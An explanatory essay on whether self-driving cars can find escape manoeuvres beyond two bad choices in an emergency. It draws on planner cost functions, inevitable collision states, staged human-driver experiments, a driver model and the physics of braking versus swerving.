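# Whether self-driving cars can find a third option in an emergency

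## What a third option is and how a driving system chooses an action

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to drive without a human at the controls. Engineers call this combination the driving system. Self-driving cars already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

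Public argument about how self-driving cars behave in an emergency often starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later reworked. In its best-known form, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the version for cars, a cyclist falls in front of the car, too close for it to stop, and an oncoming car fills the other lane, so the software must choose which to hit.

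Unlike a tram, which has to follow its rails, a car can brake and steer at once, squeeze through a gap or leave the road, and nobody knows for certain beforehand how any of these will end. People therefore often reply to the story that a human driver caught between two bad outcomes will find a third, while a machine will not.

A third option is a feasible action that avoids or reduces harm, other than the two bad choices that are first apparent. An escape that an investigator identifies later is not feasible if the car's tyres lacked the grip to complete the manoeuvre in the time available.

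### Three kinds of third option

An overlooked path runs through space that was already free. For example, if the cyclist has fallen towards the kerb, a car could brake and shift 80 centimetres to the left to pass between the cyclist and the oncoming traffic. An investigator has to reconstruct positions and speeds very precisely to show that such a path existed.

One kind of third option is to act early enough to prevent the dilemma, as when a driver notices a cyclist wobbling and hangs back. This kind is easy to undervalue because crash reports cover only the cases where nobody acted in time.

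A rule-breaking action is one that normal rules exclude, such as mounting a verge, reversing away from a hazard or crossing a solid line. Whether a machine should be allowed to do these things is partly a legal question. In a consultation that opened in November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether automated vehicles should mount the pavement. According to *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), by the British road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 52% thought this acceptable to avoid an accident and 56% to let emergency vehicles pass. The charity answered that only a full safety case could justify it.

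Engineers' definitions sometimes limit which options a car can consider. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) defines an emergency obstacle avoidance manoeuvre as one that stays within "local traffic rules", which can exclude an empty grass verge before any software runs.

### From sensors to steering

A modular driving system divides driving among components that run in sequence. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) distinguishes three levels of planning: a mission level that picks the route, a behavioural level that deals with traffic rules and other road users, and a motion level that prevents collisions from moment to moment. Emergencies are handled mostly at the motion level.

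Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Detection software groups the raw data into objects and labels them, here a cyclist and a car. Tracking software follows each object from one moment to the next to estimate its speed and heading. A prediction component then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.

The planner, the part of the system that chooses the path and speed for those seconds, then generates candidate trajectories, each a possible path with a speed profile. It scores each trajectory with a cost function, a formula that combines penalties for such things as collisions, rule violations, lost time and harsh braking, and selects the one with the lowest score. A controller turns the selected trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects any difference between the car's actual speed and steering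 angle and the desired ones.

The cycle then repeats. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for planners, gives ten times a second as a typical rate in simulators where the car's actions affect what happens next. The car therefore follows only the start of each plan before a new one replaces it.

The number of candidates can be small. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes PDM-Closed, a research planner that follows the centre line of the lane. It simulates and scores 15 trajectories, which combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: on the centre line, one metre to the left and one metre to the right. If the best trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop instead, which is a sensible default if braking usually works better than swerving. The planner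 ranks trajectories rather than choosing between victims, and it does not score a safe path that is not among the 15.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering commands. In the simplest version, developers train the network to imitate recordings of human driving, so they don't have to write a cost function by hand. This design is appealing for emergencies because the network might learn evasive maneuvers that no engineer thought to program.

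But most recordings show nothing like this. On the unfiltered driving data used for *NAVSIM*, a planner that only held its speed and heading scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. After *NAVSIM* filtered out near-trivial scenes and those with bad annotations, the planner scored 22% and the humans 95%.

Emergencies belong to the long tail, the many kinds of driving event that are rare individually but not collectively. An imitation network can handle most of these events only by generalising, which means acting well in situations unlike its training data. Developers can reduce the variety of events a system faces by narrowing its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. They cannot eliminate unfamiliar events this way, because novel situations arise even inside a well-specified domain, as Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024)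 note in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*.

Working systems mix the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A second component, a vision-language model (a network that relates images to text), interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories. Training signals can pass through the whole chain, as in an end-to-end network, but the system still produces explicit representations of objects and road elements. A separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

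Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He was speaking about competitors, but the difference between their approach and Waymo's may be smaller than it sounds. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* discusses a Waymo research system that still splits a scene into objects but learns from data which properties of each object to record.

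Every design also needs a fallback for when the system finds no good trajectory and cannot continue safely. This fallback is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it usually means stopping or pulling over. With remote assistance, people in an operations centre answer queries from a driverless car or suggest a path. This suits a car that is stuck, but it is too slow when a cyclist falls a second and a half ahead.

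### States with no way out

Sometimes there is nothing to find. Roboticists call a situation an inevitable collision state if every permitted control sequence from it ends in a collision, a concept that Thierry Fraichard and a colleague set out in *Inevitable collision states* in 2004. To write it down, let x be the car's present state (its position, heading and speed) and let U be the set of permitted control sequences, each one a complete schedule of steering, throttle and braking. Let O(t) be the set of states in which the car is touching an obstacle at time t, and let x_u(t) be the state the car reaches at time t by following the sequence u. Then:

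x is an inevitable collision state if, for every u in U, there is some t > 0 at which x_u(t) lies in O(t).

A state x is outside the region of inevitable collision if at least one sequence of actions from x avoids a collision. Steven LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020) gives a clear example of a state inside the region, a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. The region grows quickly with speed because stopping distance increases with the square of speed. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is good for a dry road, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h. If the obstacle is small, swerving can avoid a collision from some states where braking alone would not.

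The definition helps distinguish the three kinds of third option. An overlooked path that avoids the collision exists only outside states where a collision is inevitable. Inside one, a driver can at best hit something more slowly or hit something softer. An earlier action has to come before the car enters the state. Whether a rule-breaking action counts as available depends on which manoeuvres U includes. If U includes only lawful ones, a collision can count as inevitable even when the car could avoid it by driving onto a dry, open verge.

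LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a vehicle is in such a state, and *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) adds that the answer depends on the uncertain future motion of other road users.

Analysts can find an escape more easily after an emergency, because the recordings show what the other vehicles went on to do. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a search through recorded traffic for any evasive trajectory within the friction circle, the limit that tyre grip places on braking and cornering combined. Such a search can prove that an escape existed, but not that a driver or a planner could have known about it.

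### Five places to lose an option

Even when an escape exists, a driving system can miss it. Rahmani and colleagues sort the causes of difficult cases into sensing, thinking and acting. Dividing thinking into three parts gives five points where the system can fail.

1. Seeing: low sun blinds a camera, or a van hides the cyclist or the free space.
2. Understanding: the sensors register an object, but the software mislabels it or predicts its motion wrongly. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lane past it may be physically clear and the better course is still to turn around.
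3. Generating: no candidate trajectory covers the escape.
4. Scoring: the escape is among the candidates, but another one gets a lower cost.
5. Executing: the car cannot follow the selected trajectory. A planner may assume dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8 to 1, on a patch of ice where Lowe and Guvenç put the figure at 0.05 to 0.3.

The tests in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) show how much depends on the options a planner generates. PDM-Closed did best, mainly because its sideways offsets let it pass some obstacles in the lane, but its overall score was only 42%. It got past a parked car in only one of ten overtaking scenarios, the easiest, which had no oncoming traffic. With jaywalkers it did worse than a simpler planner that only follows the lane and adjusts its speed. PDM-Closed compared speeds over no more than the next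 two seconds, which was presumably too short to favour slowing early.

Generating more candidate trajectories can make the chosen one worse. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took the 64 best proposals from each of six planners and added 960 more. The best available trajectory improved by 0.22 to 1.47 points on a 100-point scale, but the one selected by a single learned scorer got worse by 1.49 to 1.89 points. More candidates give a fallible scorer more chances to choose badly, and small differences between them can matter. In one scene, two requested endpoints five centimetres apart led to scores of 100 and 0.

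Rao and colleagues' own method searches near the original proposals and accepts most changes only if two scorers agree. Across 12,146 test scenes, it rescued about 102 of the 198 plans that had scored zero, but ruined 41 other plans. It took a median of 1.31 seconds per plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres.

### Four trajectories and a bad price

A hand-written cost function can hide the best option just as well. *NAVSIM* borrowed its formula from the planner family to which PDM-Closed belongs, so the same arithmetic both grades planners and ranks candidates:

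score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for "no collisions". It is 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area at any moment and 1 otherwise. The terms in the bracket raise the score for a safe time-to-collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C). Subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a cost.

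In the example of the fallen cyclist and the oncoming car, there is now also a roadworks barrier at the right-hand edge of the asphalt. Beyond that edge is flat, empty grass, which the self-driving car can reach before it gets to the barrier. All four manoeuvres are violent and begin close to the cyclist, so suppose that each scores 0 for time-to-collision and for comfort. Only progress is left in the bracket, and the progress values here are invented.

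| Candidate trajectory | Result | NC | DAC | EP | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Hits the cyclist | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Swerve left | Hits the oncoming car | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Brake and steer right, staying on the asphalt | Hits the barrier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Steer right onto the grass | Touches nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |

The planner drives into the barrier. Leaving the road has the same cost as running over the cyclist, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Without the barrier, the three remaining candidates would tie, so the formula would give no reason to prefer the grass. Suppose the sensors, predictions and candidates stay the same, but leaving the road onto clear ground multiplies the score by 0.5 instead of 0. The grass then scores 0.5 × 5 × 0.6 / 12 = 0.125, its cost drops to 0.88, and the planner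 chooses it.

The zero is defensible, though. Over millions of ordinary miles, a low penalty for driving onto the verge could lead cars onto verges, some of which will have people on them whom the sensors missed. A commercial system's penalties will also differ from those in this research formula.

Other researchers rank rules instead of assigning a penalty for breaking each one. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks avoiding a collision above not crossing a solid line, and not crossing a solid line above not crossing a dashed one. In one scenario, the car approaches a stationary vehicle too fast to stop and can avoid a crash only by changing lanes. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a scheme that attaches exceptions to a rule, such as allowing a car to cross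 a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle if it does so cautiously.

Rankings have the same weakness as penalties, since somebody has to choose them in advance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) simulates an unavoidable crash. With a penalty on every collision, the best trajectory swerves and hits a vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving leaves more distance for braking. With a different collision penalty, the best trajectory stays in lane and hits a vehicle coming the wrong way.

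The second version of *NAVSIM* handles justified rule-breaking differently. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), this version adds driving direction and traffic lights to the tests that can reduce a score to zero, but waives any test on which the recorded human driver also scored zero. A planner therefore loses no points for leaving the road where the human left it, but still scores zero if it drives onto an empty verge that the human never used.

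## What human drivers do in staged emergencies

Researchers have staged emergencies for drivers in simulators and on closed tracks since the 1960s. They mislead the drivers about the study's purpose, then send a car, a barrel or a dummy pedestrian into their path. If human drivers have an instinct for the third option, it should show up in these experiments.

In 1994 L. D. Adams, at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, reviewed eleven works on whether drivers brake or steer to avoid an obstacle. Drivers mostly braked and were reluctant to steer, even though steering, alone or with braking, was more often the best manoeuvre than braking alone. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) also reports that braking is the most common response, both in simulators and in recordings of everyday driving.

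A 1991 experiment by Lechner and Malaterre shows that this reluctance can lead to avoidable crashes. McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues describe it in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1* (2000). Forty-nine people drove a simulator at 90 to 100 km/h towards a crossroads where they had priority. When they were between 2.0 and 2.8 seconds away, a car pulled out from the side road and stopped across their lane. Only ten drivers avoided it: six by braking, three by swerving and one by doing both. Of those who hit the car, 57% could have missed it by swerving.

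Drivers seem to know that a swerve can work later than braking can. In a 1987 study, Malaterre and colleagues asked twelve people on a racing circuit to imagine an obstacle ahead. They pressed a button at the last moment they thought they could still brake for it, and again at the last moment they thought they could still steer round it. As expected, they thought they could leave steering until later. But they never had to carry out either manoeuvre.

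Crash investigations from the same period suggest the same thing. Ferrandez and colleagues studied 72 real crashes in 1984 and concluded that a driver could have avoided 31 of them by choosing a feasible manoeuvre. In two-thirds of those cases, the manoeuvre was a swerve without braking. However, unlike the drivers, the investigators knew where the other vehicle had ended up.

### The intersection experiments

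The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran the largest experiments. It wanted to know why cars with antilock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, had more fatal single-car crashes in which the car ran off the road. One theory was that drivers panic and jerk the steering wheel, which has little effect when the car's wheels are locked but can send a car with antilock brakes off the road.

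McGehee and colleagues tested 120 drivers on the Iowa Driving Simulator and told them their task was to judge its realism. Each driver followed another car towards a rural junction and saw it pass through without trouble. When the driver was either 2.5 or 3.0 seconds from the junction, a Buick pulled out from the right and stopped halfway across the lane. There was no oncoming traffic, and a car could just fit between the Buick and the centre line.

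In *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario*, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (1999) repeated the scene with real cars on a test track. Drivers drove through the junction several times while real cars waited at its stop lines. Before the last pass, the staff replaced the waiting cars with foam replicas, and a cable pulled one of them six feet into the driver's twelve-foot lane.

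| | Iowa simulator | Dry track | Wet track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 120 | 192 | 53 |
| Speed limit | 45 or 55 mph | 45 mph | 35 mph |
| Both braked and steered | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Braked first | 79% | 47% | 46% |
| Steered first | 17% | 46% | 52% |
| Only braked | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Hit the other car | 35% | 40% | 72% |
| Left the road completely | 8 drivers | 2 drivers | None |

The remaining 4% in Iowa braked and steered at the same moment. Nobody in any of the three groups only steered.

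The Iowa drivers took an average of 0.97 seconds to start lifting off the accelerator, 1.14 seconds to move a foot to the brake and 1.65 seconds to start steering. On the dry track, braking began later, at about 1.5 seconds. A car doing 45 mph covers about 50 metres in 2.5 seconds. When the average Iowa driver given that much time reached for the brake, about 26 metres were left, and braking to a stop at 8 metres per second squared takes about 25 metres. Drivers then needed roughly another second to press the pedal all the way down, so most could no longer stop in time.

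In Iowa, giving drivers 3.0 seconds instead of 2.5 reduced the share who crashed from 60% to 10%.

Cars did not leave the road in the large numbers that had been feared. Eight left it completely in the Iowa simulator, four of them spinning off after violent steering. The simulator probably exaggerated how far drivers steered. They turned the wheel an average of 148 degrees to avoid a collision, compared with 53 degrees on the dry track, and Mazzae and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's lack of road feel and limited motion. Some drivers on the dry track may have been able to brake harder, since only 31% braked hard enough to lock the wheels or trigger the antilock system.

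### Why these drivers steered

NHTSA's researchers concluded that drivers tend to brake and steer, which seems to contradict Adams. Much of the difference comes from the scenario, which Mazzae and colleagues chose because it was likely to make people steer. The gap was in plain view, the oncoming lane was empty, and braking alone was unlikely to be enough at the shorter warning time.

Adams's follow-up experiment in 1995 shows the same effect. Drivers in a simulator were doing 89 km/h when a rock appeared 49 metres ahead, about two seconds away. According to Lowe and Guvenç, the most common response was to steer without braking, and none of the surprised drivers who only braked avoided the rock. Adams and colleagues thought the rock's small size, the empty oncoming lane and the simulator's lack of realism had probably encouraged steering.

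The studies also count steering differently. The Iowa figure of 100% includes anyone who turned the wheel by more than six degrees at any point. A study that recorded only the first response would have recorded 79% of the same drivers as braking. Older crash records may undercount steering. Before antilock brakes, a driver who locked the wheels by braking hard and then steered went more or less straight on, so an investigator could easily have missed the attempt.

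Drivers' reluctance to steer therefore seems less fixed than Adams's summary suggests. When drivers can see a gap and have little time, most steer for it, usually while braking. This is some evidence for the popular belief about human drivers, but the experimenters had built the third option into the scene, and more than a third of drivers in Iowa and on the dry track still crashed.

### When the gap is uncertain

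A newer simulator experiment at the University of Leeds varied how clear the way out was when an oncoming car steered towards the driver's lane (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025, *Looking for an out*). In the steep version, the car cut sharply across and left space on the far side of the road. In the shallow version, it came only partly into the lane and left space beside the shoulder. In the medium version, it headed straight for the driver. The car began to turn with the same time left before a collision in all three versions, and 21 or 22 drivers faced each.

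Most drivers escaped in the steep and shallow versions, and most crashed in the medium one. They had time to react, since typical responses came 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to turn. Johnson and colleagues argue that drivers crashed because they could not tell where the oncoming car would go next, and so had no escape path they could trust.

If the oncoming driver had woken up and steered back into the proper lane, for instance, a swerve into that lane could have caused the crash. A driver who hesitates may be weighing a real risk, even if the hesitation looks foolish on a recording.

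### A step-by-step model of the driver

Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo turned this explanation into a computer model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025). Waymo has a stake in the results of such work because it judges its robotaxis against a reference driver model, a simulated human driver placed in the same conflict.

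Active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience, holds that living things act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. For a driver, these include keeping a normal speed, staying in lane and not hitting anything. The model applies the theory in four steps, which it repeats many times as the scene unfolds.

The first step is perception. The model does not receive the exact distance and speed of the car ahead. It works from the angle that the car takes up in the driver's view and from how fast that angle grows, which psychologists call looming. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the angle is roughly w/d and the looming rate is roughly:

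looming rate ≈ w × v / d²

At twice the distance, the same closing speed produces a quarter of the looming. The model detects no looming below a threshold, so it detects a distant car's braking late.

Next, the model predicts what the other car will do. It keeps a set of samples, each a possible position and motion of that car, and projects each one forward with some random variation. It gives more weight to futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, for instance by staying in lane. Once that driver has broken a rule, the model gives further violations more weight than before.

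The third step determines when the model reacts. The model estimates how badly its current plan is likely to turn out and adds this "surprise" to a running total. Until the total reaches a threshold, the model only extends its current plan. The total rises faster when a threat grows quickly than when it is ambiguous.

When the total reaches the threshold, the model searches for a new plan. It tries a batch of possible plans, keeps the most promising, draws the next batch from similar plans and repeats. Schumann and colleagues limit the number of plans it can try, to reflect how little a person can think through under time pressure. The model chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score that penalises likely collisions, lost speed, leaving the lane, harsh control and thin safety margins. The score also rewards plans that would provide useful information, but removing this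 reward made little difference in these tests. Moving between pedals takes the simulated driver 0.2 seconds.

In one simulated run, the model is following another car at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind, when that car brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to change pedals. It starts to slow after 1.4 seconds, having travelled 21 metres.

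The model searches for a new plan much as a driving system's planner does, and it can miss an escape in the same way. But a planner replans continually, not only after surprise has built up.

### How well the model fits

Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three scenarios. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

In the first scenario, a car ahead brakes suddenly. Over 896 simulations, the model braked sooner when the following gap was shorter, the same pattern that a published meta-analysis found in human drivers. It also braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do.

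The second was the Leeds experiment. Like the human drivers, the model usually escaped towards the opposite lane in the steep version and towards the shoulder in the shallow one, and it usually crashed in the medium one. It matched the drivers' typical response times but not how their steering times varied between versions. In the shallow version, it typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

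For the third scenario, the researchers used a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right at a red light into the driver's path. They compared the model with 26 people in each of two variants. In one, the other car pulled away from a standstill, and both the people and the model usually avoided it. In the other, the car turned without stopping, and both the people and the model often crashed. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's. This is the most convincing of the three results because nobody had tuned the model to these data.

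Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which ones caused the crashes. Giving the model ten times as many plans to choose from cut its crash rate in the medium Leeds version from 82% to 52%.

When the researchers removed the randomness from the model's predictions, leaving a single predicted future for the other car, the model avoided every collision in the Leeds and Canadian scenarios, but only because the other car happened to keep going. Without the assumption that others obey the rules, the model also avoided nearly all the Canadian crashes, but it was far too cautious in ordinary traffic. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, it often braked to a standstill in the shallow Leeds version. It then could not move sideways, and the oncoming car hit it.

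If the model is right, people miss escapes partly because of habits that usually serve them well, such as trusting other drivers and waiting for a situation to become clearer. But a good fit does not prove that human brains work this way, because another mechanism could produce the same timings. The model handles only one other vehicle, which never reacts to it, and its responses vary less than real people's.

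Some of the model's predictions are also untested. When a car ahead brakes, the model mostly brakes at low speeds and mostly swerves, with or without braking, at high speeds. At around 54 km/h, the choice depends on the following gap. Schumann and colleagues know of no experiment that has checked this pattern in people. The model also predicts that response times stop getting shorter at about one second, however short the gap, but the existing data do not cover gaps short enough to test this.

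### The case for human improvisation

People who trust human drivers in a crisis can point to evidence from other fields. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a 1986 study by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, covered 156 decisions that experienced fire commanders described in interviews about difficult fires. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare options, but in roughly four out of five decisions the commander recognised the type of situation and knew at once what to do. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. If the first idea seemed doubtful, the commander imagined carrying it out, then adjusted it or moved on to another.

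This is a serious argument against judging people by how many options they can compare, because an expert may need to think of only one good option. The process is also quick and can produce actions that no manual describes.

US Airways Flight 1549 is a famous example of improvisation. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese soon after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The obvious choices were to turn back to LaGuardia or to try for Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that the aircraft could reach neither and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

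In its investigation of the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board had pilots fly the scenario in a simulator. Pilots who knew what was coming and immediately turned for a runway landed successfully in 8 of 15 runs. In another run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do, and failed to land successfully. The board concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. A crew could have reached a runway only if it already knew what had happened, much as the right swerve in the Leeds experiment was obvious only afterwards.

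The landing shows that a person can find a third option under great pressure. But Sullenberger had nearly 20,000 hours of flying experience, a first officer to share the work and minutes to act. An Iowa driver with 2.5 seconds used almost half of that time before reaching for the brake. Recognition might still work that quickly, but only if the situation resembles one the driver already knows. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular and people have been able to learn it through practice and feedback. Most drivers have almost no practice at swerving round a car at 45 mph.

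Human drivers have thousands of hours of practice at reading traffic, which is probably the strongest argument in their favor. A driver who senses that a waiting car is about to pull out can slow down before there is an emergency. Staged experiments measure this skill poorly because researchers try to remove the clues. In the Iowa experiment, the car in front passed safely through the junction so that drivers would expect no trouble. Even so, seven of the 120 drivers lifted off the accelerator before the Buick moved. They may have been suspicious of it or slowed for some other reason.

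Experience may also help once the emergency has begun. In a 1990 simulator study by Araki and Matsuura, a pedestrian ran out when the car was about 1.8 seconds away. Seven of the eight novices hit the pedestrian, compared with 16 of the 24 experienced drivers, but eight novices are too few to establish that experience helps.

Remembered stories make human improvisation look more reliable than it is. People retell the Hudson landing because it worked. In January 1989, the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 also had to act quickly when an engine failed, but they shut down the wrong one, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Stories about driving are similarly skewed, because drivers who swerve into a lorry may not survive to describe it, and those who swerve the same way and escape may credit instinct even if braking would have worked as well.

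Crash files have the opposite bias, because they leave out the drivers who avoided a crash. A fair comparison must count successes too, as staged experiments do. About 20% of drivers avoided a crash in Lechner and Malaterre's experiment, 65% in Iowa and 60% on NHTSA's dry track. But these figures depend heavily on how the emergency was staged. In Iowa, the share rose from 40% to 90% when drivers had an extra half-second. A driving system's record can therefore be compared with a human one only if both faced the same conflict with the same warning.

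## Whether a car should brake in a straight line or swerve

In several of the staged emergencies, drivers who braked and crashed could have escaped by swerving. They seem to have missed a third option, but braking may still have been the better policy. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) that a car facing an unavoidable crash should brake in a straight line whatever lies ahead, and that human drivers should do the same. Engineers had already said so informally. In 2016, Andrew Chatham of Google's X project said the answer to such dilemmas was almost always to "slam on the brakes".

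### Davnall's argument

The argument covers a narrow case. A well-maintained car detects an imminent collision. If it brakes in a straight line it will hit one thing, and if it swerves while braking it will hit another. Neither of them is a road vehicle. Davnall reasons as follows:

1. The choice is between risks. The trolley story fixes in advance who will die, but a designer writing software for a whole fleet knows only roughly how likely each manoeuvre is to hurt someone, and how badly.
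2. Speed does most of the harm. In a 2009 study, Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander found that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h.
3. Braking in a straight line removes the most speed. The tyres supply all the force for both slowing and turning, so a car that turns has less grip left for braking.
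4. A swerve can end in a skid. The obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance, so the car has to turn sharply for its speed. A sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one, and a spinning car may hit something side-on. At 30 mph, a driver's risk of death is about 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side.
5. The car cannot know enough to justify these extra risks. Its sensors may miss people standing behind other people. They cannot reliably tell who is frail, or which way a frightened pedestrian will jump.

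If all five premises hold, the car should make its best emergency stop. A car could learn more about the people around it from government databases or devices they carry, but Davnall thinks the loss of privacy would outweigh any benefit.

Davnall then extends the argument to a case with a real third option. An empty self-driving car is on a straight road with flat verges when the only person nearby steps out in front of it. If the car steers onto the verge and all goes well, it hits nobody. Davnall still recommends braking, because the car would have to establish that the road's grip was even, that the verge hid no bump or ditch, and that the pedestrian would not leap the same way. The physics of tyres can't settle this case because the swerve need not end in a collision, so the recommendation depends mostly on the car's limited information.

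### The friction circle

Davnall compares grip to a budget that braking and steering share. Engineers draw the budget as a circle, with braking on one axis and cornering on the other. The tyres can deliver any combination inside the circle:

a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

Here a_x is the braking deceleration, a_y is the sideways acceleration, μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared.

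Suppose the limit is 8 metres per second squared. A car cornering at 6 has √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3, left for braking. If it starts at 50 km/h and hits something 10 metres away, the impact speed is about 34 km/h. Braking in a straight line would have reduced that to 21 km/h.

However, the circle also shows that gentle steering reduces braking only slightly. A car cornering at 3 metres per second squared keeps 93% of its braking. Over the same 10 metres, it moves up to 1.4 metres sideways and ends at 24 km/h instead of 21. That could be enough to miss a cyclist who has fallen near the edge of the lane. Davnall's warning about wild swerves therefore applies less to a small change of direction under hard braking.

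### How much room each manoeuvre needs

A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). To steer around an obstacle, the car must move sideways by a width w. Under a constant sideways acceleration a_y, this takes a time t = √(2w/a_y), because w = ½a_y·t². In that time the car travels forward by about v√(2w/a_y).

With a = 8 and a_y = 6 metres per second squared, a car takes 0.82 seconds to move 2 metres aside, whatever its speed.

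| Speed | Brake to a stop | Steer 2 m aside | Steer 2 m aside and straighten up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 6.8 m | 9.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 11.3 m | 16.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 22.7 m | 32.1 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance but only doubles the steering distance. With these values, steering needs less room above about 47 km/h.

The last column matters on a real road because a car that has just cleared the obstacle is still moving sideways at 4.9 metres per second and would cross a neighbouring lane in under a second. To finish parallel to the road after moving only 2 metres sideways, the car must steer one way for half the manoeuvre and the other way for the rest, which takes a distance of 2v√(w/a_y). Steering this way needs less room than braking only at speeds above about 67 km/h.

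The table leaves out reaction time. *Lateral tracking control of all-wheel steering vehicles with intelligent tires* (2026) allows an automated car 0.3 seconds before it starts to steer round an obstacle 30 metres ahead. That delay adds 4.2 metres to either manoeuvre at 50 km/h and 8.3 metres at 100 km/h.

The table also leaves out the time that sideways acceleration takes to build up. If it rises steadily to its full value over 0.3 seconds, a car swerving 2 metres to the side needs about 2 metres more road at 50 km/h, which cancels swerving's small advantage over braking. At 100 km/h it needs about 4 metres more, but swerving still takes much less road than braking.

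Slippery roads also favour steering, at least in these formulas. Lowe and Guvenç put the friction coefficient of packed snow at 0.2 to 0.3, roughly a quarter of the value for dry asphalt. With a quarter of the grip, a car at 50 km/h needs 48.2 metres to stop and 22.7 metres to steer aside, the same as a car at 100 km/h on a dry road. But the driver or the software has to know how slippery the road is, and too much steering will make the car slide.

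### Clearing an obstacle and limiting harm

These distances help explain why Adams's review found that steering was more often the best manoeuvre. That finding is compatible with Davnall's argument, because Adams asked which manoeuvre would have avoided the obstacle, while Davnall asks which one carries the least risk when nobody can be sure what is beside the car.

Let p be the chance that a swerve ends in a crash, H_s the harm that crash would do, and H_b the harm done by braking into the obstacle. If a successful swerve does no harm, swerving is the better choice when:

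p × H_s < H_b

In Davnall's dilemma, the probability p that a swerve ends in a collision is 1, because every path ends in one. A swerve usually also makes the collision worse, so braking in a straight line is the better choice. In NHTSA's junction experiments, the researchers kept the oncoming lane empty, so p was much lower for a driver who kept control. In most real emergencies, p is between these values.

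According to figures Davnall cites, a driver's risk of death at 40 mph is about 17% in a frontal impact and 85% in an impact on the driver's side. If braking in a straight line would lead to the frontal impact and a failed swerve to the side impact, and only the driver's life counted, swerving would be worth trying only if its chance of failing were less than one in five.

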